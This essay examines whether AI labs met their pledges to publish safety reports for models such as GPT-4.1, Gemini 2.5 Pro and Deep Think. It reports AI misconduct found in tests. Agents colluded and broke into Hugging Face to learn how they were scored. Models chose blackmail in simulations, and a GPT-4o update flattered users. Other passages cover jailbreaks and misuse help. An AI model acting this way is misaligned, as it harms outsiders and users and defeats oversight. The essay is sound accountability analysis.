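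- Researchers wrote fictional scenarios by hand in which a model had the chance to do something harmful, such as blackmailing someone or leaking documents.
- An investigator agent examined each model more freely, in 50 separate investigations of about 100 turns each.

GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o4-mini were "much more willing" than o3 or the Claude models to cooperate with simulated misuse. They gave detailed help with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request. The Guardian's *ChatGPT offered bomb recipes and hacking tips during safety tests* (2025) described a test in which a simulated user asked about weaknesses at sporting events and gave "security planning" as the reason. The model then gave details about explosives and particular arenas.

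GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 were also the models that most often ended up validating simulated users' delusions after initially pushing back. This matters because OpenAI was offering GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT subscribers, and a delusional user can come to harm without any criminal intent.

The results do not show how often GPT-4.1 helped real criminals. Both companies had relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models, and Anthropic acknowledged that such safeguards might block many of these kinds of misuse in practice. The scenarios were artificial, and in some of them the simulated developers had given the models permissive instructions. Anthropic also competes with OpenAI and used its own Claude models to score many of the conversations, which could have introduced bias.

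These problems are less serious for the comparison between GPT-4.1 and o3, since both are OpenAI models and Anthropic tested them in the same exercise. Anthropic also warned that its setup may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage, which would make o3's better behavior even more striking.

OpenAI's half of the exercise supports the same conclusion. OpenAI (2025) used a newer version of StrongReject with 60 forbidden questions and about 20 variations of each. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were easier to jailbreak than o3, o4-mini and the two Claude models. Rewriting a harmful request as a question about the past worked much more consistently on them than on o3. OpenAI found that the automatic grader made many errors, but still considered the overall trend "extremely clear".

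In OpenAI's favor, GPT-4o shared these weaknesses and already had a system card. OpenAI also pointed out that it had reported the problem in earlier system cards and on the hub. A system card for GPT-4.1 might mostly have confirmed what careful readers already suspected.

There is some evidence that GPT-4.1 was easier to misuse than GPT-4o. SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, set up a financial adviser chatbot with 11 security rules and gave GPT-4.1 the same instructions it had used with GPT-4o. CyberScoop reported that GPT-4.1 allowed more misuse than the older model, though misuse fell after SplxAI rewrote the instructions. OpenAI had warned developers in its launch post that GPT-4.1 could be more literal and that they should be specific. But it presented this as advice on getting good results, so developers would have had to work out for themselves that it applied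 to security.

Mowshowitz's post also quotes Jan Betley, who studies how training a model on a narrow bad habit can make it misbehave more generally. Betley found GPT-4.1 "much better than 4o" at going wrong in this way, meaning it was more prone to the problem. A one-line remark is weak evidence, but developers who planned to retrain GPT-4.1 would have wanted to know whether OpenAI had checked for this.

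Weaker models aren't always worse behaved. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* tested 16 models in simulated situations where harmful actions such as blackmail were the only way to reach their goals. According to figures that Willison reproduced, GPT-4.1 resorted to blackmail in 80% of the samples in one scenario, compared with 96% for Claude Opus 4 and 95% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are stronger models. A rate of 80% would still belong in a safety report.

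Models at the same level also behave differently. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues asked recent models to persuade people of harmful views. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied on extreme topics, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request without a jailbreak. A company's newer models can also have new weaknesses. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported that Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 more open to misuse in some settings where they operate a computer.

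A model's capability ranking is therefore a reasonable guide to the worst thing it could help someone do, but a poor guide to whether it would help. The only way to find that out is to test each model.

### Cheaper models can also add risk

Capability rankings leave out price. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4.1 mini matches or beats GPT-4o on intelligence tests while costing 83% less. Mowshowitz argued that lower cost and higher speed can effectively create new risks by making some harmful uses practical or profitable for the first time.

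Suppose a scam brings in $1 per thousand messages and a model capable of writing them costs $2 per thousand, so nobody would run the scam. If a new model writes them for 83% less, or 34 cents per thousand, the scam makes money. The new model is no more capable than the old one, so a scope clause based on capability would not account for the change.

Not every price cut needs a system card, since cheaper models also help many more honest users, and most of a scammer's other costs stay the same. But a company that advertises a model as cheap enough for mass use has a weak case for calling the release too minor to report on.

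OpenAI has since reported on small models and models built for speed. The *GPT-5 System Card* describes the smallest GPT-5 reasoning model as the successor to GPT-4.1 nano, and an appendix evaluates models outside the card's main focus. In May 2026, OpenAI published the separate *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* for a model in its faster "Instant" line, with sections on forbidden content, jailbreaks and health.

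## Has the model been "released"? The case of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, about three weeks before OpenAI launched GPT-4.1. OpenAI could say it had a stronger model than GPT-4.1, but Google presented Gemini 2.5 Pro as its best. In the launch post, *Gemini 2.5*, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, Kavukcuoglu (2025), wrote that the model "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins".

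Google's published scores mostly support this. With a single attempt at each question, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on seven of the ten tests for which at least one rival also had a score. It lost on two coding tests and a test of factual recall. These results easily put it above the fixed July 2023 bar, and there is a good case that it also passed the moving bar.

Google said Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card because the release was "experimental". The dispute was therefore about what counts as a release and when the report is due.

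### What Google published, and when

On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, explained the company's approach to TechCrunch. According to TIME, Doshi said that Google puts out an experimental model in a limited way, collects feedback, improves the model, and publishes its model card when it goes into production. Doshi added that Google had already run safety tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

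By then the release was fairly broad. Google had first offered the model to developers and paying subscribers, but a few days before Doshi spoke, it opened the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. Google wrote on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

| Date in 2025 | Days since launch | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Google releases the model as "experimental" |
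| 2 April | 8 | A spokesperson calls the card "forthcoming" |
| 16 April | 22 | Google publishes the first model card |
| 28 April | 34 | Google replaces it with a 17-page version |
| 9 May | 45 | Google updates the card to cover a newer version of the model |
| 17 June | 84 | Google declares the model generally available and publishes a technical report |
| 27 June | 94 | Google updates the card again |

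The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) has seven pages and a cover, though Fortune counted six pages and TIME eight. Its safety figures come from five automated tests that compare the model with the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. The main safety limitations it lists are that the model refuses some harmless requests and can sound "preachy". It also mentions tests under the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy on severe risks, but omits their results. Google promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities "soon".

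In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kahn and Nolan (2025) quote Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI governance. He called the report "meager documentation" and saw a "race to the bottom". They also quote a Google spokesperson, who said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that the company had reneged on its commitments, and added that a fuller report would follow "once per model family".

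The longer card added results for the most serious dangers. Google's framework defines critical capability levels, the points at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Google also sets alert thresholds well below those levels, as an early warning. In the 9 May version of the card, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of the critical levels but had passed one alert threshold, for help with cyberattacks. A model reaches the critical level for that danger if it can cut the cost of a high-impact attack to a tenth or less. Google thought a revised model might reach that level within a few months, so the company began testing more often and sped up work on its safeguards.

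The model had solved 4 of 12 hacking challenges that Google rates as being at the level of an experienced professional. This doesn't mean it could carry out dangerous attacks, but anyone who gave it access to a company network in April might have wanted to know about the alert.

Some of the earlier figures also changed. The first card reported a 12.6-point improvement over Gemini 1.5 Pro at following instructions safely, but the May version reported 4.3 points for the same model. The improvement in safety on image questions fell from 4.2 points to 0.8, while the improvement on text rose from 3.6 to 7. Google said it had improved its tests, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

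The technical report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), added two things that the White House list requires and the card lacked. The first was a discussion of bias, in which Google found that its models were more likely to make unfounded guesses about people in images if those people had lighter skin. The second was results from adversarial tests. In one test, Google asked Gemini to summarise an email containing hidden instructions to send the user's private information to an attacker. The most successful of three attack methods worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 63.8% of test scenarios. That was a big improvement on Gemini 1.5 Pro, but developers connecting the model to people's inboxes had good reason to want the figure before June.

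*We're expanding our Gemini 2.5 family of models* (Doshi, 2025) announced the general availability of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17 June and linked to the longer report. The report was therefore on time by Google's own definition of a finished release, which is general availability. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) mistakenly dates the report to late June, months after the full release.

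### Does an experimental version count?

The White House pledge covers "public releases". It doesn't require a release to be final, and it has no exemption for tests. Google's staff also used the word "release" in its ordinary sense. Kavukcuoglu called the experimental version "our first 2.5 release" in his post.

Google's better argument is that an experimental model is still changing, so a report on it may soon be out of date. Google offered three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in about ten weeks, dated 25 March, 6 May and 5 June. The last became the stable version, according to *Gemini 2.5*, a post on Google's developer blog. Requiring a long new report for every fix could discourage companies from fixing their models.

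But the May card shows that an update can take little work. Google added a column of results for the new version, repeated some of the hacking tests, and explained in a sentence or two where it relied on earlier results. It could have handled the March version the same way, by publishing what it had and correcting it later.

A small trial might also deserve different treatment, because few people would call it a public release if a company showed an unfinished model to 500 volunteers who knew what they were testing. That argument is hard to make for a model that anyone with a free account can use. Businesses didn't treat the later preview versions as experiments either. Doshi's June post names Snap and SmartBear among organisations that had used the latest versions in production "for the last few weeks".

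OpenAI's system card for GPT-4.5, itself a "research preview", shows that a company can report on a model that it still considers unfinished.

The labels are also easy to change. Google launched the March model as "Experimental", then called it "Preview" in its first card. In a footnote to the May card, Google changed the name back to "Experimental (03-25)", because "Preview" now meant the May version. If the duty to report depended on such a label, Google could have created or removed that duty by renaming the model.

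The choice of release date can decide whether a model is in scope. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, the day of Google's first card. Google's May card gives scores for both o3 and the 6 May version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on seven tests, and o3 did better on six. A company could argue that an experimental launch isn't a release and that the moving bar applies only when it declares the model final. If a rival overtook the model before then, the company would owe no report, even if millions of people had used the model while it was the best in the world. Google did not make this argument, and it improved the model again before June.

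### A promise without a deadline

If the March launch was a public release, Google owed a report on it, which it eventually published. The companies promised to "publish reports" but set no deadline, so Google broke no express term by publishing late.

Parts of the text imply that the report should come with the release. The White House document opens by describing a duty to make products safe "before introducing them to the public", and it lists publishing the results of safety assessments as part of that duty. The reports are also meant to inform users, and people started using Gemini 2.5 Pro on the first day.

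The required contents support the same conclusion. They include adversarial tests "conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment". A company has to run such tests before deploying the model, so it should have the results by then.

However, the opening describes general principles, and the companies' promises come later. The drafters also specified timing in the fifth commitment, on labelling AI-generated media, which applies to systems "introduced after the watermarking system is developed". They could have added "at the time of release" to the sixth commitment but didn't.

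When a contract sets no date for performance, the standard legal approach is to require performance within a reasonable time. The pledge isn't a contract, but this approach fits it well. A company could take a few days to correct a chart, but it couldn't wait until users have moved on to the next model.

How long Google could reasonably take to publish the card depends on how much it had finished by 25 March. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, quote a spokesperson who said that Google had completed "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before the release. Assurance evaluations are done by staff outside the team that builds the model. Results from both kinds of test appear in the first card. If the spokesperson was right, Google had the material for most of the card's safety section on launch day, and it is hard to see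 why a few pages took another 22 days.

Bankston suggested two possible explanations for why the first card did not include tests for severe dangers. Either Google had not finished testing its most powerful model before releasing it, or it had finished and was holding back the results until the model reached all users.

There is some evidence for the first explanation. The spokesperson's list of pre-release tests did not include those for severe dangers. In the May card, Google wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical level. A company that launched before completing the new tests would need to rely on that kind of reasoning. The card's wording also changed. In April, Google wrote that a range of evaluations, including the Frontier Safety Framework tests, "were held prior to release". In May, it wrote only that the evaluations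 "were conducted", and it described the framework tests separately.

None of this proves that the tests were unfinished. Google tests at regular intervals and leaves a safety margin large enough to cover the models in between, so it would have cited the Gemini 2.0 results even if the tests were finished. The change in wording may be ordinary editing. But if the tests were unfinished, that was a bigger problem than the late model card.

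Google met the wording of the White House pledge, but late on any sensible reading. The most accurate single verdict is "published late", with the number of days. The text doesn't support calling the pledge broken, and calling it kept would leave out the weeks when hundreds of millions of people could use the model without a report.

### The lawmakers' letter

The dispute resumed in August 2025, when 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its promises. The campaign group PauseAI UK organised the letter, which was addressed to the company's chief executive. *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (PauseAI UK, 2025) now lists 63 signatories from the UK Parliament and the assemblies in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

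The lawmakers relied on the Seoul commitments, citing promises to test models "before deploying" them, to be open about the testing, and to disclose how outside bodies such as governments take part. They rejected the "experimental" label, arguing that a model is "deployed in every meaningful sense" once anyone on the internet can use it. They asked Google to do three things:

1. Define deployment so that it includes any model the public can access.
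2. Publish a timeline for the safety reports on all future models.
3. State for each release which government agencies and independent groups are testing the model, and when.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, "including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments". It added that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute. But Google also told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after the release on 25 March.

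Both sides could be right about testing, because they meant different things by "deploy", a term that laws have since defined. If deployment means general availability, it happened on 17 June, after outside testers had spent weeks with the model. The lawmakers argued that it means public access, which began on 25 March, before the institute had seen the model. Even on that definition, Google could argue that its own tests were enough, because the commitment to involve independent evaluators applies only "as appropriate".

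The outside testing that Google described in June can be criticized under either definition of "released". The groups tested the 6 May preview, so their findings came too late for the March launch, and they did not test the final version.

The lawmakers had a better case on the disclosure of outside testing. Signatories to the Seoul commitments promised to explain "how, if at all," governments and other outside bodies are involved in assessing risks. The words "if at all" mean that a company that involved nobody has to say so. Nolan and Kahn had asked Google in the spring whether the British or American government institute had evaluated the model, and Google didn't answer. It named the UK institute to TIME only in August, along with three private testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The Seoul text sets no deadline for this disclosure either, but avoiding a direct question is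 more than a delay.

The letter was less fair about the documents. In it, the lawmakers complained that only a "minimal" card had appeared a month after the launch. The first card came 22 days after the launch, and the 17-page version followed 12 days later. When the lawmakers published their letter, the technical report had been online for ten weeks. Its section on external testing described the outside groups' work but did not name them.

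Google has since become much faster at publishing model cards. Willison linked to the card for Gemini 3 Pro on the day that model was released in November 2025. (Gemini 3 Deep Think raised a separate dispute, about whether it was a new model.) In 2026 Google released four of its smaller Flash models in 106 days (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*). Google's website lists a card for each, and the card for the latest, Gemini 3.8 Flash, is dated the day of its launch. If Google can do this for a new model every few weeks, it is not unreasonable to ask for a same-day card.

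Most dates on that list are for a card's latest update, so they can't always show whether the card was late. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, is dated 27 June 2025, more than two months after its first card. If the date matches the launch, the card must have existed by then, but a later date could mean either a late card or a recent correction.

### Deep research and Gemini 2.0 Pro

OpenAI took advantage of the lack of a deadline before Google did. It launched deep research in February 2025 and said it had done "rigorous safety testing". It published the system card 22 days later, according to TIME, the same delay as Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

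If OpenAI had finished its testing at launch, it had results to publish then, so its delay is no easier to excuse than Google's. The delay drew less attention, perhaps because OpenAI's first card was complete, while Google's left out the results critics most wanted.

Gemini 2.0 Pro never got its own card. Google's list has cards for two smaller models in the same family, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite. According to a footnote, Gemini 2.0 Pro "was released as an experimental model only". Under the approach Doshi described, Google publishes the card when a model goes into production, so a model that never goes into production never needs one, however many people use it.

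Google had material for a report on Gemini 2.0 Pro, and some of it is scattered through the reports on its successor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The June 2025 technical report mentions that Gemini 2.0 Pro went through external safety testing, and Google used the older model's results for comparison in the documents on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Whether Google was obliged to publish a model card for Gemini 2.0 Pro depends on which bar applies. The model almost certainly cleared the fixed bar of July 2023, since it was two generations newer than PaLM 2, the model named in the text. It is less clear whether it cleared the moving bar. Either way, the footnote is a poor reason for the omission because, according to the footnote itself, Google released the model.

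### Models that the public never gets

A company can also use a model only internally, for research or to write its own software. The White House reporting pledge does not cover such a model, however capable, because the pledge applies only to publicly released models.

The drafters did have unreleased models in mind. In the third commitment, the companies promised to protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. In the second, they promised to work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities with each other and with governments. So the companies accepted that a model can be dangerous before its release, but did not promise to tell the public about that danger.

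In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation run by OpenAI. (An agent is a model that carries out long tasks by itself.) METR's report *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been looking for information on how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

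In this case, OpenAI's own testing harmed an outsider, Hugging Face. A system card published on launch day would have come too late to warn Hugging Face, and the White House pledge would not have required a card if OpenAI had never released the system.

The Seoul commitments might work better, because their reporting pledge doesn't depend on a release. On a plain reading, it covers a model that only the company's staff can use. But outsiders may not know that such a model exists, let alone when to expect a report on it.

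There are good reasons to start the duty at release. Companies train many models that they soon discard, and a report on each would waste the testers' time and reveal research plans to competitors. Most people also encounter a model only after its release. These reasons are much weaker when a company uses a model every day for months and gives it access to the company's code and computers.

Some models fall between internal use and public release. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. It published a system card for the model, but it could have kept the White House reporting pledge without one, because such limited access is not a "public release" in the ordinary sense.

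## Is it a new model or a version of an old one?

The White House pledge covers only "new" releases, and companies change their models far more often than they rename them. GPT-4.1 clearly counted as new because OpenAI introduced it as a new model. But when a company updates a model under its old name, or adds a more powerful mode, it can argue that its earlier report still applies.

The pledge doesn't make clear whether "new", like "significant", describes the model or the release. If it describes the release, a significant update needs a report whatever the company calls it, but if it describes the model, someone has to decide when a changed model becomes a new one. The red-teaming commitment refers to releases "of new models", which supports the second reading. The Seoul commitments avoid the problem because their line on reporting doesn't contain "new".

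### Four ways to change a model without renaming it

Companies build a language model in two stages. Pre-training on a huge collection of text produces a base model, which has most of the finished model's knowledge and ability. In post-training, they teach it to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests.

The most common kind of update is more post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works for ChatGPT. Staff try out many small adjustments separately, then combine them into one updated model. During training, OpenAI rates the model's answers on whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and on whether users like them. The model's behavior depends on how much each rating counts. Because the base model is the same, a company can say that the update knows little that the old version didn't. The shared base model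 is weaker evidence that the update behaves like the old version, since the model learned to refuse requests during post-training.

In distillation, a company trains a smaller model on the answers of a larger one. The company can argue that the copy is no more capable than the original, which already has a report. This is usually true, but the copy may learn the original's skills without learning to refuse the same requests.

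A company can also get better answers from an unchanged model by using more computation for each one. The model might reason for longer, or make several attempts in parallel and keep the best. Suppose a model solves a problem 20% of the time. If it makes ten independent attempts and can recognise a correct solution, its chance of success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Real attempts are less independent, and some answers are hard to check. Still, the same model can score very differently depending on how much computation the company uses per question.

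The quickest way to change a model's behavior is to edit its system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. This requires no training and can take effect within hours.

### Google's three ways of reporting on Deep Think

Deep Think is a mode in which Google's Gemini models test several hypotheses at once before answering. Google has reported on it in three ways.

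| Version | Date | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | A separate model card, with full tests for severe risks |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | November 2025 | Two sentences in the card for Gemini 3 Pro |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, updated | 12 February 2026 | None on the day; results a week later in the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro |

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) says the company ran full evaluations because of the model's "exceptional differences" from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Deep Think scored 60.7% on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%. Google had also given Deep Think extra training in multi-step reasoning, so the two differed in more than their settings.

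In the tests, Deep Think became the first Gemini model to reach the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google could not at first rule out that the model had also reached the critical level, so it added safeguards as a precaution. It later concluded that the model had not reached that level, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). None of these findings were in the report for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

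Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) described Deep Think as "an optional setting". It has one sentence on Deep Think's ordinary safety tests and another on its tests for severe risks, both reporting results consistent with those for Gemini 3 Pro. That is very brief, but readers learn that Google tested the mode and what it concluded.

### The February 2026 update

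On 12 February 2026, Google gave subscribers to its AI Ultra plan an updated Deep Think and offered selected researchers and companies access through its API. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require working out an unfamiliar pattern, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google published no safety results for the update that day.

The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes two replies. A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. When the group followed up, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

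On 19 February Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project inferred that the updated Deep Think had already been running on an entirely new model. If so, Google's customers had been using an unannounced frontier model for seven days while the company pointed to tests of the model's predecessor.

Google's pages now support most of that inference. Its launch post, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, called the new model "the upgraded core intelligence" behind the previous week's breakthroughs. A later Google DeepMind product page, *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, labels the 84.6% score "Gemini 3.1 Deep Think Feb 2026" and describes the mode as built on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

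"Entirely new" is harder to support. The Google DeepMind card for Gemini 3.1 Pro states that the model is based on Gemini 3 Pro, and refers readers to Gemini 3 Pro's card for its architecture and training data. Gemini 3.1 Pro may be Gemini 3 Pro with more training, which may be what the spokesperson loosely meant. Google hasn't said whether the version it offered on 12 February was identical to the one it released a week later.

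So Google was probably offering a substantially improved model under the old name, and its first answer was misleading at best. The evidence doesn't show that anyone at Google meant to mislead.

### Did the update trigger Google's own rule?

At the time, Google was using version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). Under this framework, Google assesses the risks of a new frontier model for its first external deployment. Later versions of the model need another assessment if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

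The framework doesn't define "material", and Google decides which updates qualify. It also allows Google to skip steps "where a previous risk assessment is still appropriate". According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google's position was that the update created no duty under the framework, though the company had run extra tests and would share them soon. Mowshowitz welcomed the tests but called it unacceptable to delay them and to claim they weren't required.

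Google could say that skill at abstract puzzles has little to do with weapons or hacking. But the update also did much better on tests closer to those dangers:

| Test | Gemini 3 Pro | Updated Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 31.1% | 84.6% |
| International Chemistry Olympiad 2025, theory | 69.6% | 82.8% |
| International Physics Olympiad 2025, theory | 76.3% | 87.7% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 2512 | 3455 |
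| MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | 81.0% | 81.5% |

These figures overstate what changed in February because they compare the updated Deep Think with Gemini 3 Pro in its ordinary mode, not with the previous Deep Think. Still, Google called the release "a major update", and a major update with gains like these very likely counts as "a material increase in performance".

The card of 19 February reported a full evaluation that focused on Deep Think mode. On a set of AI research tasks, the model averaged 1.27 times the human baseline, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. It also solved three tests of situational awareness (whether a model can work out facts about its own circumstances) almost every time, which no other model had done consistently. Its hacking skills had improved. But it didn't reach any critical level, and it didn't cross any alert threshold that Gemini 3 Pro hadn't already crossed.

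Google was therefore right that the old conclusion still applied, even though the old measurements no longer did. Users could not have known either fact on 12 February.

The rule only requires Google to assess the risk, not to publish the result. If Google finished its extra evaluations before launch, it may have followed its framework without telling the public anything. The duty to publish comes from the White House and Seoul pledges. The fairest verdict under the White House pledge is that Google reported on the update a week late.

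Google changed the rule two months later. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, an updated model needs a full assessment only if it has either meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and Google also believes that the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. In version 3.0, this second condition was the explanation for the rule, not part of the test.

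The new version of the framework also defines "model". It treats two versions as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. Gemini 3.1 Pro would probably count as a version of Gemini 3 Pro under that definition. The change makes the framework clearer about what Google will do, but it would also have made Google's position in February easier to defend. Outsiders can't check what Google believes about its own risk assessment the way they can look up a benchmark score.

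### Does more thinking time make a new model?

Before Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, many people assumed that the February update was Gemini 3 Pro with more computation. Mowshowitz quotes Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, who defended Google on that assumption. Brown argued that releasing the Deep Think mode would add little danger, because anyone willing to pay could already build a system around an existing model that used even more computation. He thought companies should instead test each model assuming that someone will spend heavily on it, perhaps $1,000 on a single problem.

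This is a good argument about what the first report should contain. If Google had tested Gemini 3 Pro with that much computation, a later mode that used less would hold few surprises. If the first report covered only settings that use little computation, readers can learn little from it about a setting that uses a lot.

Mowshowitz replied that working out how to spend $1,000 usefully is a large part of the difficulty. A company that packages the method as a button gives it to people who could never have built it. He thought a mode needs its own tests if the company's method is noticeably better than what outsiders could already do.

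In this case, the new model explains most of the jump. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 without Deep Think, which accounts for 46 of the 53.5 points between Gemini 3 Pro and the updated Deep Think. Google also found that Deep Think was considerably worse than the ordinary mode at hacking tasks after accounting for the cost of computation. The extra thinking time was probably the less risky part of the update, and Google's first answer left out the new model, which mattered more.

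### How OpenAI handles variants

OpenAI often covers a model and its more expensive setting in one card. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model with parallel computation at run time. OpenAI generally treats the results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for Pro, and tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed.

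This still relies on OpenAI's judgement, but readers learn on launch day which results carry over and why, so they can disagree with particular decisions. Google's customers had no comparable information when the updated Deep Think came out.

OpenAI had treated o3-pro similarly in June 2025. It published no separate card for the model, which spends longer on each answer than o3. In the release notes, it referred readers to the o3 card because the underlying model was the same.

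OpenAI trained a version of o3 further on software engineering for Codex, its coding agent, and reported on it in an addendum to the card for o3 and o4-mini. By February 2026 a Codex model, GPT-5.3-Codex, had its own safety report. According to Gallagher, it was the first model that OpenAI classified as High in cybersecurity. On page 29 of the report, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards might not appear to meet its framework's standard. OpenAI's explanation was that the wording was ambiguous, which Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler disputed.

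The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach one of its danger thresholds, unless existing safeguards already address the risk. Its examples include new frontier models, major changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, and incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly large gains in capability. The last example is a little circular, because OpenAI has to test an update before it can know that the gains are unexpectedly large. OpenAI can detect such gains with inexpensive automated tests, provided it runs them on every update.

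The same version dropped an earlier promise about fine-tuned models. In 2023 OpenAI had said it would test both its base models and copies it had deliberately trained for particular kinds of misuse. The copies were never products, but they showed how dangerous a model could become with further training, which gave some idea of what later variants might do. Without such tests, a report on the original model is weaker evidence that a variant is safe.

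### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI thought was subtle

All of these triggers depend on a company recognising that a change is significant before releasing it. OpenAI failed to do so in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT.

OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns, including about users' mental health. By Sunday 27 April the company knew something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

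The cause was a combination of small changes. OpenAI had added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. It had also tried to make better use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

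Before launch, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive response from users. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy.

OpenAI expected "a fairly subtle update" and did not announce it in advance. It said it publishes system cards for "big new launches". Since May 2024 it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, without treating each as a new model.

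A trigger based on capability would probably have missed the problem, because the update mainly changed how GPT-4o responded to users. A model can become more flattering without becoming better at chemistry or hacking. Google's phrase "meaningful new capabilities" has the same weakness.

A system card might not have helped much either, because OpenAI hadn't tested for flattery and the tests it did run looked fine. But a short note on what had changed would have told outsiders that OpenAI was now training on users' ratings. Some of them might have guessed that this would lead to flattery, and users who noticed the flattery would at least have known that the model had changed.

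OpenAI similarly concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to block a release. It also promised to announce updates to ChatGPT's models, even those that seemed subtle, and to explain known limitations.

### When a variant needs its own report

No single test separates a new model from an old one, and laws that use phrases such as "substantially modified" face the same difficulty. But some signs make it much harder for a company to rely on its earlier report:

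1. The company has trained the model further. Google's cards have a field for this, called "model dependencies". For Gemini 3 Pro it says that the model is not a modification of an earlier one, while for Gemini 3.1 Pro it names Gemini 3 Pro.
2. The variant is much better at something close to a known danger. A large gain in chemistry matters more than the same gain in drawing.
3. The original was already near a danger threshold, so a small improvement could be enough to cross it. Google did extra hacking tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro for this reason.
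4. The company has changed what it rewards in training, as OpenAI did with users' ratings. This can alter the model's behavior while its benchmark scores stay the same.
5. The company ran new safety tests on the variant. It evidently doubted that the old results were enough, and it now has new ones to publish.

A change in the system prompt or a little more thinking time often shows none of these signs. A company can then reasonably rely on its old report, though it should say so.

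Full tests for every update would be impractical, because a model may change while testers are still at work, and a company that started again after each change might never finish. The outside groups that tested Gemini 3 Pro, for example, used an earlier version. Google then ran limited additional tests for weapons risks on the final version and found no reason to repeat the full set.

Google kept the Gemini 3.1 Pro card to nine pages by referring to the Gemini 3 Pro card for most of the background, which left room for the new results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2026) does the same. A card can leave out too much this way. Mowshowitz found the Gemini 3.1 Pro card thin and thought that brief summaries of the severe-risk tests set a poor precedent for a model that might be the best in the world. For a minor chatbot update, though, a dated paragraph on what the company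 changed and which tests it repeated would usually be enough.

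## Does the vague qualifier explain which reports are missing?

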